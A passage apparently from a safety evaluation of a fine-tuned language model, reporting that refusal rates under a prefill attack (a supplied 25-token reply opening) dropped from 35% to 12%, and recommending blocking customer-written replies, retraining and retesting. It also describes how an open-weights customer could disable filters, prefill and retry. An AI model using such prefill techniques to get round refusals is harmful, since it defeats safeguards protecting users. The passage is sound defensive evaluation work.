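The ordinary refusal test alone would have missed the main problem, because it showed only two new failures, which are weak evidence of a change. With a 25-token opening supplied, the refusal rate fell from 35% before fine-tuning to 12% after it, a drop of 23 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6. The fine-tuned model's rate is also too close to the base model's to tell them apart. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have removed most of the refusal that remained after the supplied opening, while hardly affecting refusals at the start of a response.

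The company should stop accepting customer-written replies immediately, since that needs no retraining. It can then retrain the model, choose a cache format for the new weights and adjust the filters, in that order, because each step can change the results of the ones after it. Before release, it should rerun all the tests on the finished system.

If a customer later asks to run a copy on its own servers, the company will need to reassess the model without most of these safeguards. The customer could switch off the filters, write any opening for the model's reply and try as often as it liked, so the company would have to rely on whatever refusal behaviour remained in the weights.
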